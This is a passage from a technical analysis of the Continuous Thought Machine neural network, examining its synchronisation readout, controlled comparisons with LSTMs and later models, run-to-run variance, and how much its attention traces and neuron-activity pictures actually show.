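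In practice, the products of neurons' outputs are not constant, and training can counteract the effect. Training penalises a confident wrong answer at the most certain tick, so the network may learn to reduce its activity late in the run. The formula shows only that certainty can rise without progress on the problem. This matters because Darlow and colleagues attribute the CTM's well-calibrated probabilities to the growth of certainty over the ticks. A researcher could measure the effect by recomputing a trained network's predictions with the factor √t removed.

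Sakana AI's code defines the output stage as a single linear layer, with no normalisation step between the synchronisation values and the scores to undo the growth. The layer also adds a bias to each class's score, a learned constant that the published equation omits. Because the bias stays the same size while the rest of the score grows, the network's answer can change even when its neurons do the same thing at every tick. If the bias favours B by 1 and the steady activity favours A by 0.5 at tick 1, then B leads at tick 1 with a probability of 0.62, the classes are level at tick 4, and A has a probability of 0.93 at tick 50.

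The attention query is also a linear function of synchronisation values. If biases are ignored, steady activity therefore doubles the attention scores between tick 1 and tick 4. If three tokens start with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights go from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A heat map would show attention becoming more concentrated on one token, even though the relative sizes of the three scores had not changed.

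Darlow and colleagues justify the square root differently, saying that it stops any single pair from dominating. It can't do this for pairs without decay, because the network divides them all by the same √t, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. It helps to balance pairs with different decay rates, because a pair with faster decay has a smaller total weight. The photograph network had almost no decay, so its pairs needed little balancing.

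Sakana's later network, the Continuous Memory Machine, no longer uses the square root. Regan and colleagues explain in an appendix that the square root makes the size of the synchronisation values depend on the number of ticks. They divide by the total weight instead, which gives a true weighted average, and say that this allows the network to run for longer than it did in training. Their concern about run length has the same cause as the one about certainty. When the CTM's developers ran the maze network for twice its usual 75 ticks, for example, steady activity could have produced values up to 41% larger than the largest it could produce by the end of a training run.

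Regan and colleagues also apply RMSNorm, which divides the list of synchronisation values by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. This keeps the overall magnitude of the values about the same at every tick. Steady activity then gives a steady prediction, and the network can become more certain only by changing the pattern of values across pairs.

### Splitting an answer by pair and tick

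The same simplicity that loses order has an advantage for anyone who wants to explain an answer. The readout multiplies the synchronisation values by fixed weights and adds them up, and each synchronisation value is itself a sum over ticks. The score for a class c therefore splits exactly into one term for each pair and tick, plus the bias:

y_c(t) = b_c + Σ_pairs Σ_τ ( W_c,ij · wᵢⱼ(τ) · zᵢ(τ) · zⱼ(τ) / √βᵢⱼ(t) )

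W_c,ij is the readout weight that links the pair to the class, wᵢⱼ(τ) is the decay weight of tick τ, and βᵢⱼ(t) is the pair's total weight up to tick t. In the example with three neurons, class A had a score of 2 at tick 4. The pair (i, j) contributed 1 from tick 1 and 1 from tick 3, and the pair (i, k) contributed 0.

A score in the photograph network has 409,800 such terms at tick 50, and one in the maze network has 39,600 at tick 75. Adding up the terms for each tick gives one number per tick. For a photograph of a husky, one could compute how much each of the 50 ticks contributed to the lead of the "husky" score over the "wolf" score. Breaking down the difference between two scores makes more sense than breaking down a single score, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A query's attention scores for the tokens can be broken down in the same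 way, before the softmax function is applied.

Unlike an attention trace, this account of the readout is faithful by construction. An LSTM's answer can be split into contributions from each neuron at the current tick, but not from each tick, because its readout doesn't use earlier values directly. The split over ticks doesn't require synchronisation, since any network whose answer is a weighted sum of its activity at successive ticks would allow it, with single neurons in place of pairs.

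The decomposition doesn't explain how the neurons' values arose. A term from tick 30 contains the product of two values that depend, through the synapse model and the neuron-level models, on the other neurons, on what attention retrieved and on many earlier ticks. If the decisive information arrived at tick 5 and the selected neurons responded to it only at tick 30, the contribution would appear at tick 30. Matching each tick's contribution to where attention pointed at that tick would also be a mistake, because the attention output doesn't reach the neurons until the next tick.

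The terms also do not predict what would happen if part of the run were different. Subtracting the contribution of tick 30 gives the score that the readout would produce without that tick's products, with everything else held fixed. But if the neurons had behaved differently at tick 30, all the later ticks could have changed too. Large positive and negative terms can also cancel, so the largest terms may not determine the answer.

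Even the division into pairs is partly a matter of choice. In the maze network, the readout uses every pair among 32 neurons, which gives 528 pair terms for each score. If there is no decay, one can rewrite these as at most 32 terms, each the weighted square of a mixture of the neurons' values. Both versions give the same total and the same contribution from each tick, but they break the total into different causes, so the split by tick is less arbitrary than the split by pair.

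### Related models

Multiplying activations and adding up the products is an old technique. A network with fast weights changes a table of numbers while it runs and uses the table as a memory. Regan and colleagues cite Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 work as an early example. At each step, such a network produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, multiplies each entry of the key by each entry of the value, and adds the products to the table. To recall something, it multiplies the table by a query, which returns mostly the values whose keys resemble the query. This is equivalent to linear attention, which is attention without the softmax function.

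The CTM's running totals grow in the same way, with the neurons' post-activations as both key and value, though it keeps only some of the entries. But the CTM multiplies these totals by readout weights that are fixed after training, rather than by a query that depends on what is needed at the moment, so it can't look up a past tick by its content. That helps to explain why the CTM retained almost nothing when it had to reproduce a long sequence, even though it added every tick to its totals.

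Bilinear pooling, an image recognition technique, is also closely related to synchronisation. It multiplies pairs of image features at each location and adds up the products over all locations. The result records which features occurred together but not where, just as synchronisation without decay records which neurons were active together but not when.

Other models make synchrony part of how neurons affect one another. In the complex-valued networks of David Reichert and Thomas Serre, each neuron has a phase and a strength. Inputs in the same phase reinforce each other, and inputs in opposite phases cancel, so neurons that respond to the same object can group by sharing a phase. Takeru Miyato and colleagues built networks from artificial Kuramoto neurons, which pull one another towards alignment and are named after a mathematical model of coupled oscillators. Darlow and colleagues cite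 this work for waves of activity that resemble those in the CTM.

The CTM has no direct counterpart to Fries's idea of communication through aligned rhythms. Its synapse model mixes the neurons' latest values without using their synchronisation, so two neurons do not influence each other more strongly when they are in step. The CTM measures the neurons' joint activity after it occurs, and feeds the measurement back only through attention.

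## Controlled comparisons: whether synchronisation improves performance

The formula determines what a network can read from synchronisation, but we have to train networks with and without it to find out whether it improves performance. Most published comparisons are between the CTM and an LSTM, which lacks the synchronisation readout and also the private neuron networks, the table of past signals and the deep synapse model. A better score for the CTM is therefore evidence for the whole design rather than for any one part of it.

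### Mazes

The CTM's largest lead was on mazes. Darlow and colleagues generated 50,000 mazes on a 39 by 39 grid, trained the networks on 45,000 and tested them on the other 5,000. Each network had to output the route as a list of 100 moves: left, right, up, down, or "wait" for any places left after the route ended. The team compared the CTM with a feed-forward network and with LSTMs of one, two and three layers, each run with both 50 and 75 ticks.

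The CTM and the LSTMs received tokens without position labels, so they had to infer the maze's layout from the tokens' contents. The feed-forward network received all the tokens at once in a fixed order, which preserved their positions. During training, the team scored the recurrent networks only on the opening moves they already got right plus the next five, so they could learn the route gradually.

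The CTM learned the training mazes almost perfectly and stayed accurate on long routes in the test mazes. The best LSTM, with one layer and 50 ticks, went wrong after about 20 moves. The feed-forward network did much better on the training mazes than on new ones. In the technical report, Darlow and colleagues plot these results as curves and do not state how many random seeds they used.

The CTM had 32.0 million parameters, compared with 42.3 to 109.4 million for the LSTMs and 54.8 million for the feed-forward network, so larger size can't explain its better performance. But the LSTMs gained nothing from their extra parameters, because Darlow and colleagues struggled to keep their training stable, especially with more layers or more ticks. The comparison mainly shows that the CTM was easier to train. Darlow and colleagues note that it worked with minimal tuning, while the LSTMs were still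 hard to train after a lot of tuning.

The team also tested the CTM on routes longer than the 100 moves it can output, by moving the starting point to the end of the predicted route and rerunning the network as often as necessary. This worked almost perfectly for routes of any length on mazes of the training size, but accuracy declined on 99 by 99 mazes. The test covers only the CTM, so it measures the network's reliability without showing which component is responsible for it.

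### Photographs

The CTM reached 72.47% top-1 and 89.89% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet-1K, where top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right category is among the network's first five choices. These figures are weak evidence about whether synchronisation improves performance, because there is no matched baseline that uses another readout on the same backbone with the same training.

CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, provided a fairer test. The team used a weak backbone of five convolutional layers so that differences between the networks that followed it would show. The CTM and the LSTM had about the same number of parameters, ran for 50 ticks, attended to the image at every tick and trained with the same loss. Averaged over three seeds, the CTM had the best test accuracy, and the LSTM was only marginally better than a feed-forward network. The LSTM was again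 unstable, so the team had to lower the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for all three networks. The comparison also did not match computation, since the CTM took about 2.4 times as long as the LSTM to process an image.

Darlow and colleagues also varied the number of neurons and ticks in the CTM on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred categories. Test accuracy rose with the number of neurons up to a point, then fell, perhaps because the largest networks needed more training. The number of ticks made little difference, although 50 ticks gave the best result. If accuracy barely depends on how long the network runs, classifying photographs is a poor test of a representation that builds up over time.

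### Parity and arithmetic

In the parity task, the network receives 64 values, each 1 or −1, and has to output the sign of the running product at every position. The CTMs were compared with single-layer LSTMs that had the same number of ticks and parameters, with three seeds per configuration. The CTMs used the certainty-based loss, while the LSTMs used a loss at the final tick, which worked better for them. This difference should, if anything, have favoured the LSTMs.

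The best LSTM, with 10 ticks, reached 67% accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, so a network could score 67% by getting the first 22 positions right and guessing the other 42. LSTMs with more ticks were unstable. Some CTMs with 75 or 100 ticks reached 100%. With 75 ticks, three runs differed only in their random seed. Two solved the task completely, and the third settled on a worse solution.

The difference was smaller when both models had the same number of ticks. A CTM with 10 ticks got about the first half of the sequence right, which corresponds to roughly 75% accuracy if it guessed the rest, compared with the LSTM's 67%. Most of the CTM's lead came from its ability to use more ticks. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the CTMs with 50 and 75 ticks had the same number of parameters.

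The LSTM can compute parity when it receives the bits one at a time. In their 2026 paper on the CTM's successor, Regan and colleagues gave networks of about 60,000 parameters up to 40 bits in this way and asked whether the number of ones was odd. The LSTM did well, as did nearly all the other networks. It only needs to remember one sign and flip it when necessary. The LSTM that failed the 2025 task had 5 million parameters, but it received all 64 values at once and had to learn to fetch them through attention in a useful order, which was evidently the hard part.

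An experiment with handwritten MNIST digits varies the number of ticks independently of the problem's difficulty. The networks saw up to four digits, one after another, followed by instructions such as "take the second digit, subtract the first", and had to output the last digit of the result. Darlow and colleagues trained CTMs and LSTMs of equal size with either one or ten ticks per input, again with three seeds.

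With one tick per input, the LSTM outperformed the CTM. With ten, all three CTMs exceeded 96% on the hardest problems, which had four digits and four operations, while none of the LSTMs exceeded 21%. The only change was the length of the run, which rose from about 14 ticks to about 140 for the hardest problems. Darlow and colleagues say they aren't claiming the CTM can do something an LSTM cannot.

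*Continuous Thought Machines* presents the result as evidence that synchronisation can serve as a memory, because the digits had dropped out of the table of past signals by the time the network had to answer. The CTM must have kept them somewhere else, but neurons can also retain a signal by passing it repeatedly through the synapse model, as in any recurrent network. This experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

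In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the CTM performed about as well as an LSTM of equal size over three runs per task. The tasks were to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a two-jointed arm and find a goal in a set of four rooms. The team hid the speeds in the first two tasks and limited the view in the third, so that the networks had to remember earlier observations. Both networks used between one and five ticks per observation.

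### Why more ticks might favour the CTM

The CTM did no better than the LSTM with few ticks, but much better on tasks where the networks had to learn a procedure over many ticks. One plausible reason is that training corrects each weight by tracing how it affected the loss, which is harder over many ticks in an LSTM. Activity at tick 5 can affect the answer at tick 75 only through the 70 steps in between, so the correction must be calculated back through all of them. It may shrink towards zero or grow out of control, although the LSTM's gates reduce the problem.

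In the CTM, the synchronisation value at tick 75 includes the product from tick 5 as a term, so the correction can reach that early activity directly. The table of past signals provides another shortcut, which spans up to 25 ticks in the maze network. Darlow and colleagues did not test this explanation. If this explanation is right, synchronisation helps because it sums activity over the run. A running total of each neuron's values would then provide the same shortcut without multiplying pairs of neurons' values.

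### The 2026 retraining

The best evidence on how much maze results vary comes from Regan and colleagues' paper introducing the Continuous Memory Machine. This network keeps the CTM's neuron-level models and synchronisation, and adds a second table as long-term memory. At every tick, a transformer updates both tables, and information can pass between them. The team trained the new network, the CTM and several others on 39 by 39 mazes, with three seeds and about 10 million parameters for each network. This was Sakana's own work rather than an independent replication, but the team's aim had changed from presenting the CTM in 2025 to outperforming it in 2026.

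The table shows the percentage of test mazes on which each network got all 100 moves right. The Differentiable Neural Computer is an older recurrent network with a separate memory that it can read from and write to.

| Network | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 12.8 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 13.8 |
| CTM | 18.2 | 82.0 | 12.0 | 37.4 |
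| Continuous Memory Machine | 71.3 | 22.8 | 90.7 | 61.6 |
| Same, without long-term memory | 86.6 | 42.9 | 1.7 | 43.8 |
| Same, with an LSTM in place of the CTM parts | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The CTM's best run solved almost seven times as many mazes as its worst. Counting solved mazes exaggerates the differences between runs, because one wrong move makes the whole maze count as unsolved. The three runs got 87%, 98% and 82% of individual moves right. Even so, a single training run is weak evidence of how good the design is. The same caution applies to the 2025 maze result, because Darlow and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used for it.

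The successor's lead over the CTM is uncertain. Its mean is 24 percentage points higher, but the standard error of that difference (roughly how much it would vary if the team repeated the whole experiment) is about 30 points. The CTM's best run also beat two of the successor's three. If the true difference is 24 points and the runs vary this much, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 37 runs of each network. A single run of the successor took 127.5 hours on an H100 AI processor.

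The CTM's lead over the LSTM is more secure. All three CTM runs beat all three LSTM runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the designs were equally good. The worst CTM run got 82% of moves right, well above the 59% of the best LSTM run. This LSTM had an extra normalisation step, and all its runs completed the full training, so the lead doesn't depend on LSTMs whose training broke down.

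The Differentiable Neural Computer, which has neither synchronisation nor neuron-level models, got 83% of moves right on average, about as many as the weakest CTM run. A network can evidently get most of a route right without synchronisation, though none of the Differentiable Neural Computer's runs came near the CTM's best.

It would be wrong to read the mean of 37.4% as a failure to reproduce the 2025 result, because the team changed nearly everything about the training:

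| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks | 75 | 50 |
| Parameters | 32 million | about 10 million |
| Mazes per training step | 64 | 1,024 |
| Training steps | 1 million | about 400,000 |
| Learning rate | at most 0.0001, falling to zero | 0.001 |
| Moves scored beyond those already right | 5 | 25 |

The 2026 step count assumes that the team used the original 45,000 training mazes. The smaller CTM saw about six times as many examples in total, but had fewer ticks, fewer parameters and fewer weight updates. Any of these changes could have lowered its accuracy or made it more dependent on the seed.

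On ImageNet-100, a hundred-category subset of ImageNet, the CTM reached 89.4%, a plain recurrent network 89.6% and an LSTM 89.7%. Every network that trained reliably scored between 89.3% and 89.7%, so synchronisation made no visible difference. The test could hardly have revealed one, because Regan and colleagues took the image tokens from a frozen, pretrained network. According to the appendix, the tokens came from the second-last of its twelve blocks, by which point most of the recognition is done. The main text mentions the first two blocks instead, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies near 90%.

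The CTM also did slightly worse than the LSTM on a task that required learning from examples during a run. The networks saw 20 noisy examples of an unknown linear function, then predicted its value for new inputs. The CTM's predictions were close enough to count as correct 8.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the LSTM and 30.6% for the Continuous Memory Machine. With 10 examples, the CTM scored 4.9% and the LSTM 6.4%.

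### Removing synchronisation alone

The closest thing to a comparison of the CTM with and without synchronisation comes from the team's early versions, which used a snapshot representation. Darlow and colleagues give two different explanations for why those versions failed. In the technical report, they blame unsteady values and answers timed to the scored tick, the two problems described earlier. In the NeurIPS version, they say snapshots were too constraining, because a readout from the neurons' current values ties those values to the task and limits the patterns of activity the neurons can produce.

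These explanations suggest different remedies, some of which don't involve synchronisation. Averaging over ticks would steady an oscillating readout. The early team did something similar when it summed a set of internal values or the class scores over the ticks, without multiplying pairs. An accuracy figure for that version would help show whether the multiplication matters.

The CTM's final loss does not score predictions at a fixed tick, so it could have solved the timing problem without a change of readout. Darlow and colleagues do not say whether they trained a snapshot version with this loss.

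A network can avoid the constraint on its neurons' activity by reading from only a few of them. The maze CTM already reads from only 64 of its 2,048 neurons, and a snapshot readout from the same 64 would leave the others just as unconstrained.

The NeurIPS version contains the most relevant experiment. On a maze task, Darlow and colleagues compared the full CTM with a variant without neuron-level models, a variant without synchronisation, and an LSTM with synchronisation added. They matched the parameter counts of the CTM variants so that removing a component did not also make the network smaller.

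The conclusion that the combination of synchronisation and neuron-level models is key implies that neither is enough by itself. If synchronisation were enough, the LSTM with synchronisation, or the CTM without neuron-level models, should have done about as well as the full network. It would make sense for synchronisation to need neuron-level models, because a synchronisation value without decay does not depend on the order of the ticks, and neuron-level models can make the network sensitive to that order. The experiment therefore supports the claim that synchronisation improves performance on mazes in a network that already has neuron-level models.

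The comparison can't show which property of synchronisation is responsible for any difference in performance if the variant without it used a snapshot of the neurons' activations at one tick, because a snapshot lacks both the multiplication of pairs and the sum over ticks. The trained networks' decay rates are near zero, which may suggest that the sum is useful. But the rates start at zero, and they may have stayed close to it because changing them made little difference to performance.

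The 2026 paper does not settle whether synchronisation improves performance. In one ablation, Regan and colleagues replaced the CTM parts of the Continuous Memory Machine with an LSTM, keeping the long-term memory and the transformer that updates it. Mean accuracy on full mazes fell from 61.6% to 2.1%, and all three runs with the LSTM were far below all three with the CTM parts. The CTM parts clearly matter, but the replacement removed the neuron-level models and synchronisation together. It also replaced the table of recent signals, ten columns wide in the maze network, with a single list of values, so the transformer received much less input.

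The same drop could have occurred whether synchronisation contributed nothing or everything. Regan and colleagues attribute the difference to the table of recent signals and the processing by individual neurons, without mentioning synchronisation. To isolate the effect of synchronisation, they would have to keep the neuron-level models and the table and change only the readout.

Their analysis of the long-term memory shows why such care is necessary. The Continuous Memory Machine had the highest mean accuracy on mazes, but Regan and colleagues credit the improvement to the transformer's ordinary feed-forward layers rather than to the long-term memory, the model's main innovation. When they examined the transformer on mazes, the entries in the short-term table put all their attention on a dummy entry that contributes nothing, and so took nothing from the long-term table. If all the runs worked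 like this, much of the 18-point difference between the versions with and without long-term memory may also be due to chance.

### Accuracy and readability

Changing only the readout can show that one representation makes a task easier to learn than another. If accuracy falls when a snapshot of the neurons' activity replaces synchronisation, the way synchronisation represents that activity was helping the readout.

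The CTM has to compute every answer from synchronisation, so its 89.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100 depended on synchronisation as much as its maze results did. The plain recurrent network reached the same accuracy by another method, so equal accuracy doesn't show that a network makes no use of synchronisation.

Neither result shows whether an observer can follow what the network does. In the parity experiment, two CTMs that differed only in their seed both reached perfect accuracy, so their scores alone could not show that one attended to the sequence from beginning to end and the other from end to beginning.

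## Pictures of single runs: mazes, photographs and neuron activity

An attention trace shows where a network attends while it works out its answer, which an accuracy score does not show. The maze traces are the best-known pictures of the CTM, and each comes from a single run of a trained network on one maze.

### What a maze picture contains

The input is an image of 39 by 39 pixels, with a red pixel at the start of the route and a green one at the end. The backbone, the first part of a ResNet-34, turns this into a 10 by 10 grid of tokens, so each token stands for a patch about four pixels wide. At every tick, Darlow and colleagues average the attention weights of the network's sixteen heads and lay the result over the maze as a heat map. They also compute its centre of mass, the average position of the tokens weighted by attention:

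c(t) = Σ wₖ(t) · pₖ

Here wₖ(t) is the average weight of token k at tick t, and pₖ is the token's position. Arrows trace the movement of this centre and change colour over the run. Next to the arrows, the technical report shows the route the network predicts at several ticks.

The predicted route and the attention trace are different kinds of evidence. Training rewards the network for predicting a correct route, but no term in the loss rewards attention for following that route. A well-trained network will therefore predict a correct route whatever it attends to, so only the attention trace can be surprising. The captions make the two easy to confuse. In the technical report, the arrows mark the centre of attention, but in the NeurIPS version, Darlow and colleagues describe the network as "imagining a route (arrows)".

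The trace is also coarser than it looks. Several moves can fall within one patch, so the trace can't show individual moves. If corridors and walls are one pixel wide, as the single red pixel suggests, a patch can contain parts of two parallel corridors, and we can't tell from attention to the patch which one matters. The arrows look finer than the grid because a centre of mass can fall between tokens. The centre can even fall where there is no attention, such as in the wall between the two ends of a U-shaped corridor when each end has half the weight.

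Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. In an appendix to the NeurIPS version, Darlow and colleagues report that some heads followed the route from start to end while others attended broadly to the maze. If twelve heads concentrate on column 2 of the grid and four spread their attention evenly over all ten columns, the centre of mass is at column 2.9, which describes neither group.

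### Position without position labels

In both texts, the authors interpret the trace as a sign of an internal map. They argue that the CTM has to build its own representation of the maze's layout and can only move its attention along the route by "imagining" what lies ahead. They compare this to what psychologists call episodic future thinking, or picturing events in one's own future.

The argument depends on the lack of positional embeddings, which are numbers added to each token to mark its place in the grid. Without them, attention treats the tokens as an unordered collection. A query can match only a token's content, so two tokens with identical content always receive the same weight. The network therefore can't select a patch by its position, such as the one to the right of the current patch. Darlow and colleagues left out positional embeddings to force the network to build its own spatial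 representation and to let the same network process mazes of any size.

But a convolutional backbone can supply information about position by another route. Each of its layers computes a value at every place from a neighbourhood of three by three values. At the border, part of this neighbourhood lies outside the image, and networks usually fill the gap with zeros, which is called padding. Padding makes the border detectable. Take a row of ten 1s and a layer that adds each number to its two neighbours:

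| | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |

All the inputs were the same, but after two layers the values depend on the distance from the edge. Each further layer extends this effect one place inwards. If the learned weights treat left and right differently, the values could also depend on which edge is nearer. Omitting positional embeddings therefore makes position harder to use, but the tokens may still contain it. Nobody has published a measurement of how much positional information the maze tokens contain.

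In principle, the backbone can also give every token information from the whole maze, rather than just one patch, before the first tick. In the standard layout of a ResNet-34, the part used here has 15 convolutions. Each one widens the region that a token depends on, by one pixel in the first layer and by four pixels in each of the last seven. With the pooling step after the first layer, this region extends 44 pixels in every direction, which is more than the width of the maze. However, distant pixels usually have much less influence than near ones.

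This matters because parts of a maze can be solved with local steps. A corridor pixel with walls on three sides is a dead end. Unless it is the start or the end, one can mark it as wall and repeat. In a maze without loops, only the route remains once every dead end is gone. Each step uses only a pixel's immediate neighbours, which suits a convolution. Darlow and colleagues know that networks can learn such local methods. To discourage this, they required the output to be a list of moves rather than a label for every pixel. But this restricts only the final answer, so the backbone could still mark likely parts of the route and leave the CTM to turn the marks into moves. The trace would then look the same, even though much of the search would have happened before the first tick.

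The backbone probably can't do all of this, because fifteen layers are enough to fill in only the shorter dead ends. The feed-forward network also received ResNet features, passed them through one hidden layer, and did poorly on new mazes.

The network could also solve the maze step by step, in the order the trace shows, without an internal map. Neighbouring tokens depend on many of the same pixels, so the value that the network retrieves from one patch can contain a partial description of the next. The network could turn this description into its next query, though it would still need some way to choose a branch at each junction. Even a perfectly faithful trace therefore wouldn't establish that the CTM represents the maze as a whole.

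Some runs suggest that the network searches during the ticks. Darlow and colleagues report in the NeurIPS version that attention sometimes starts down a wrong path and soon switches to the right one, and they provide a video of one such run. Such a detour would be hard to explain if the backbone had already determined the route. They don't report how often these detours happen.

### A task that runs from start to end

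Sakana AI wrote in its announcement that path-following "emerges naturally from the model's architecture". The team did not train the attention to follow paths, but it did build an order into the task. The network has to list its moves from the start of the path, and the training curriculum also begins there, scoring the moves already right plus the next five. If the first 12 moves are right, for example, the loss covers the first 17.

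The network therefore learns later moves by extending a method that already works for earlier ones. An obvious way is to use later ticks for later moves, which would produce a trace from start to end. A CTM trained on the whole route at once might attend in a different order, but the NeurIPS version doesn't include that comparison.

However, the curriculum doesn't dictate the order in which the network works out the moves within a run. The network predicts all 100 moves at every tick, and the loss doesn't require it to get the early ones right first. Darlow and colleagues also describe a CTM that learned another pattern under tight constraints, such as 50 ticks for routes of 150 or 200 moves. Its attention repeatedly jumped a short way ahead and traced the route backwards, until it reached the end. If the team used the same curriculum for this network, the curriculum permits more than one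 order.

Early in training, the researchers also saw a pattern they call a "double take". Attention moved quickly along an approximate route, then returned to the start and followed it again more slowly. This behaviour disappeared as the network improved, and the researchers regard it as wasted computation. In those runs, the network must already have had some information about the route before the slow pass, so a picture of that pass alone would have been misleading about when the network found the route.

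The predicted routes in the technical report could be used to check whether the network works out the route as its attention advances. If it does, the correct part of the prediction should grow at about the same pace as attention moves along the route. If the whole prediction is right while attention is still near the start, the network has already found the route that its attention is following. Darlow and colleagues show predictions and attention together for individual mazes but don't measure how closely their progress matches across the test set.

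A plot of attention in a network without synchronisation would also help. The LSTM attended to the same tokens, so the team could have plotted its attention too, but the NeurIPS version and its appendices contain no picture of a baseline's attention. The best LSTM got roughly the first 20 moves right. If its attention also followed the path over those moves, path-following would not depend on synchronisation. The CTM's trace would look more distinctive if the LSTM's attention strayed from the path even while its answers were right.

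### Attention beyond the hundredth move

One of the maze pictures is harder to explain by the curriculum. Darlow and colleagues cut the training routes off at 100 moves, so no training example rewarded attention for going further. They then gave the network a maze with a much longer route and let it run for twice its usual 75 ticks, and its attention continued along the rest of the route. They conclude that the network learned a general procedure instead of memorising its training data.

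High accuracy on unseen mazes already ruled out simple memorisation. The picture also shows that path-following continues past the point where it was useful in training. This fits a procedure such as "move on to the next part of the corridor", but it would also fit a backbone that marks the whole route, with attention drifting along the marks.

The same picture weakens the evidence that attention helps produce the answer. The output holds only 100 moves, but in this run attention followed the route past that point, where it couldn't contribute any moves to the answer. It may also have followed the route within the first 100 moves without contributing to the answer.

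The pictures of 99 by 99 mazes show long predicted routes coloured from red to blue, with one colour for each run of the network from a new starting point. A route of 350 moves needs at least four runs. A program outside the network tracks the position between runs and discards any moves after an invalid one. Darlow and colleagues list preserving the neurons' activity from one run to the next as future work, so each run presumably starts afresh.

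These pictures therefore don't show how attention moves through a large maze. The team suggests that accuracy fell on larger mazes because the start and end were further apart, but the backbone could also explain the drop. Padding would give different cues in a larger grid, and the backbone's reach of 44 pixels no longer covers the whole maze. The network still worked to some extent, though, so it can't depend entirely on a fixed set of positions or on tokens that reflect the entire maze.

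### "Looking around" in photographs

For photographs, Darlow and colleagues make two kinds of still picture. One shows a heat map for each of the sixteen heads, averaged over all 50 ticks, which removes the order in which each head attended to places. The other averages over the heads, which removes the differences between them, and draws an approximate centre of mass as arrows from red to blue. The caption refers to an appendix for the method behind the arrows, but that appendix lists only the network's design and training settings. The team recommends watching the videos, which show each tick separately.

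In these pictures, attention shifts between regions, sometimes concentrating on a nose or an outline and sometimes spreading out. In the most striking example, from the announcement, attention on a photograph of a gorilla moves from the eyes to the nose to the mouth. Sakana AI calls this "remarkably similar to human visual attention" but doesn't compare it with recordings of people's eye movements. The comparisons between the CTM and people, on CIFAR-10, cover accuracy, confidence and reaction times.

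Averaging across attention heads can create apparent movement. Suppose one of two heads concentrates on column 3 of a 14-column grid while the other spreads its attention evenly, so the centre of mass is at 5.25. Later, the first head spreads its attention evenly and the second concentrates on column 12, which puts the centre at 9.75. The arrow moves 4.5 columns to the right, although neither head has moved its focus from one place to another. Darlow and colleagues saw signs of such changes in the photograph network, which seemed to alternate between broad and narrow attention.

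Part of the smoothness comes from the synchronisation formula. Without decay, a pair's value changes from one tick to the next as follows:

S(t + 1) = √( t / (t + 1) ) · S(t) + zᵢ(t + 1) · zⱼ(t + 1) / √(t + 1)

At tick 2, the old value and the new product both have a weight of 0.71. At tick 50, the old value has a weight of 0.99 and the new product only 0.14. The query is a linear function of these values, so it changes little between ticks late in a run. Tokens from neighbouring patches also tend to have similar keys, because they depend on many of the same pixels. A slowly changing query will therefore often move attention to a neighbouring patch, even if another part of the image would be more useful. In the technical report, Darlow and colleagues describe the smooth transitions as a property that emerges during training. Training may well determine where attention goes, but the formula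 makes gradual movement more likely from the start.

In the NeurIPS version, Darlow and colleagues write that the path across a photograph "emerges without any training signal". The network isn't given labels for where to attend, but their observations suggest that training on the image categories produces the path. Early in training, the network's attention doesn't move around the photograph, and it becomes more varied as training continues.

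A heat map also looks more precise than the tokens behind it. When the map highlights a gorilla's nose, the network has used the token centred there, but that token can contain information from elsewhere in the photograph. Darlow and colleagues altered the first layer of their ResNet-152 to limit this effect. Based on that network's standard layout, a token can still depend on a region about 725 pixels wide, more than three times the width of the 224-pixel image. As with the mazes, nearby pixels will usually matter most, but attention to the nose doesn't prove that the network used the nose.

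It is also unclear how much the later movement of attention contributes. For most images, the network reaches a certainty of 0.8 in fewer than 10 of its 50 ticks, so a picture with arrows for all 50 mostly shows attention after the network has reached a confident answer. Recurrent networks with moving attention also predate the CTM. Darlow and colleagues cite Kelvin Xu and colleagues, who used one to caption photographs in 2015.

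### Neuron traces

Other graphs each plot one neuron's post-activations over the ticks, with a bold line for one image and faint lines for others. Some activations rise once, others oscillate, and many neurons respond differently to different images. Darlow and colleagues compare such graphs for the CIFAR-10 network with those of an LSTM, whose neurons vary much less. They take this as evidence that neuron-level models and synchronisation make neural dynamics "a fundamental computational tool".

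The graphs show that the CTM's activity is more varied than the LSTM's, but the architecture makes some of this variety likely. Each CTM neuron has its own network, which processes the last 15 signals in this experiment and can produce very different curves from similar input. LSTM neurons all follow the same update rule, and their memory cells can hold a value unchanged for many ticks. Steady values also give the LSTM a steady answer, whereas the CTM's sums over the run can stay steady while its neurons fluctuate.

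Darlow and colleagues report that the neurons show no periodic activity before training, and that their behaviour becomes richer and more periodic as training proceeds. They also found that normalising the neurons' input histories produced more periodic behaviour from the start, but performance was generally worse, so more periodic activity doesn't necessarily make a better network.

The reinforcement-learning experiments also show that more varied neuron activity need not mean better performance. In the four-room navigation task, the CTM's activity was visibly more varied than the LSTM's, yet the two performed about equally well. In the cart and arm tasks, the LSTM's neurons oscillated too, in time with the back-and-forth motion. Darlow and colleagues say in the technical report that they have given no practical reason why the complex patterns in the photograph network should be useful.

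One practical use of the graphs is finding "dead" neurons, which contribute little because their activity hardly changes between images. The team spotted one in its own figure.

### Travelling waves

The team also arranged all the neurons of the photograph network on a map and coloured each by its activity. In a video of the map, bands of activity seem to travel across it, resembling the waves that neuroscientists record in the cortex.

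UMAP set the positions on this map. It turns long lists of numbers into points on a plane, keeping similar lists close together as far as possible. Each neuron's list contained its post-activations for 200 images, so neurons that behave alike appear near each other on the map, regardless of their order in the network. Darlow and colleagues give the length of each list as 200 × 5 = 1,000 numbers. All 50 ticks would give 10,000, so they either used five ticks per image or made a mistake.

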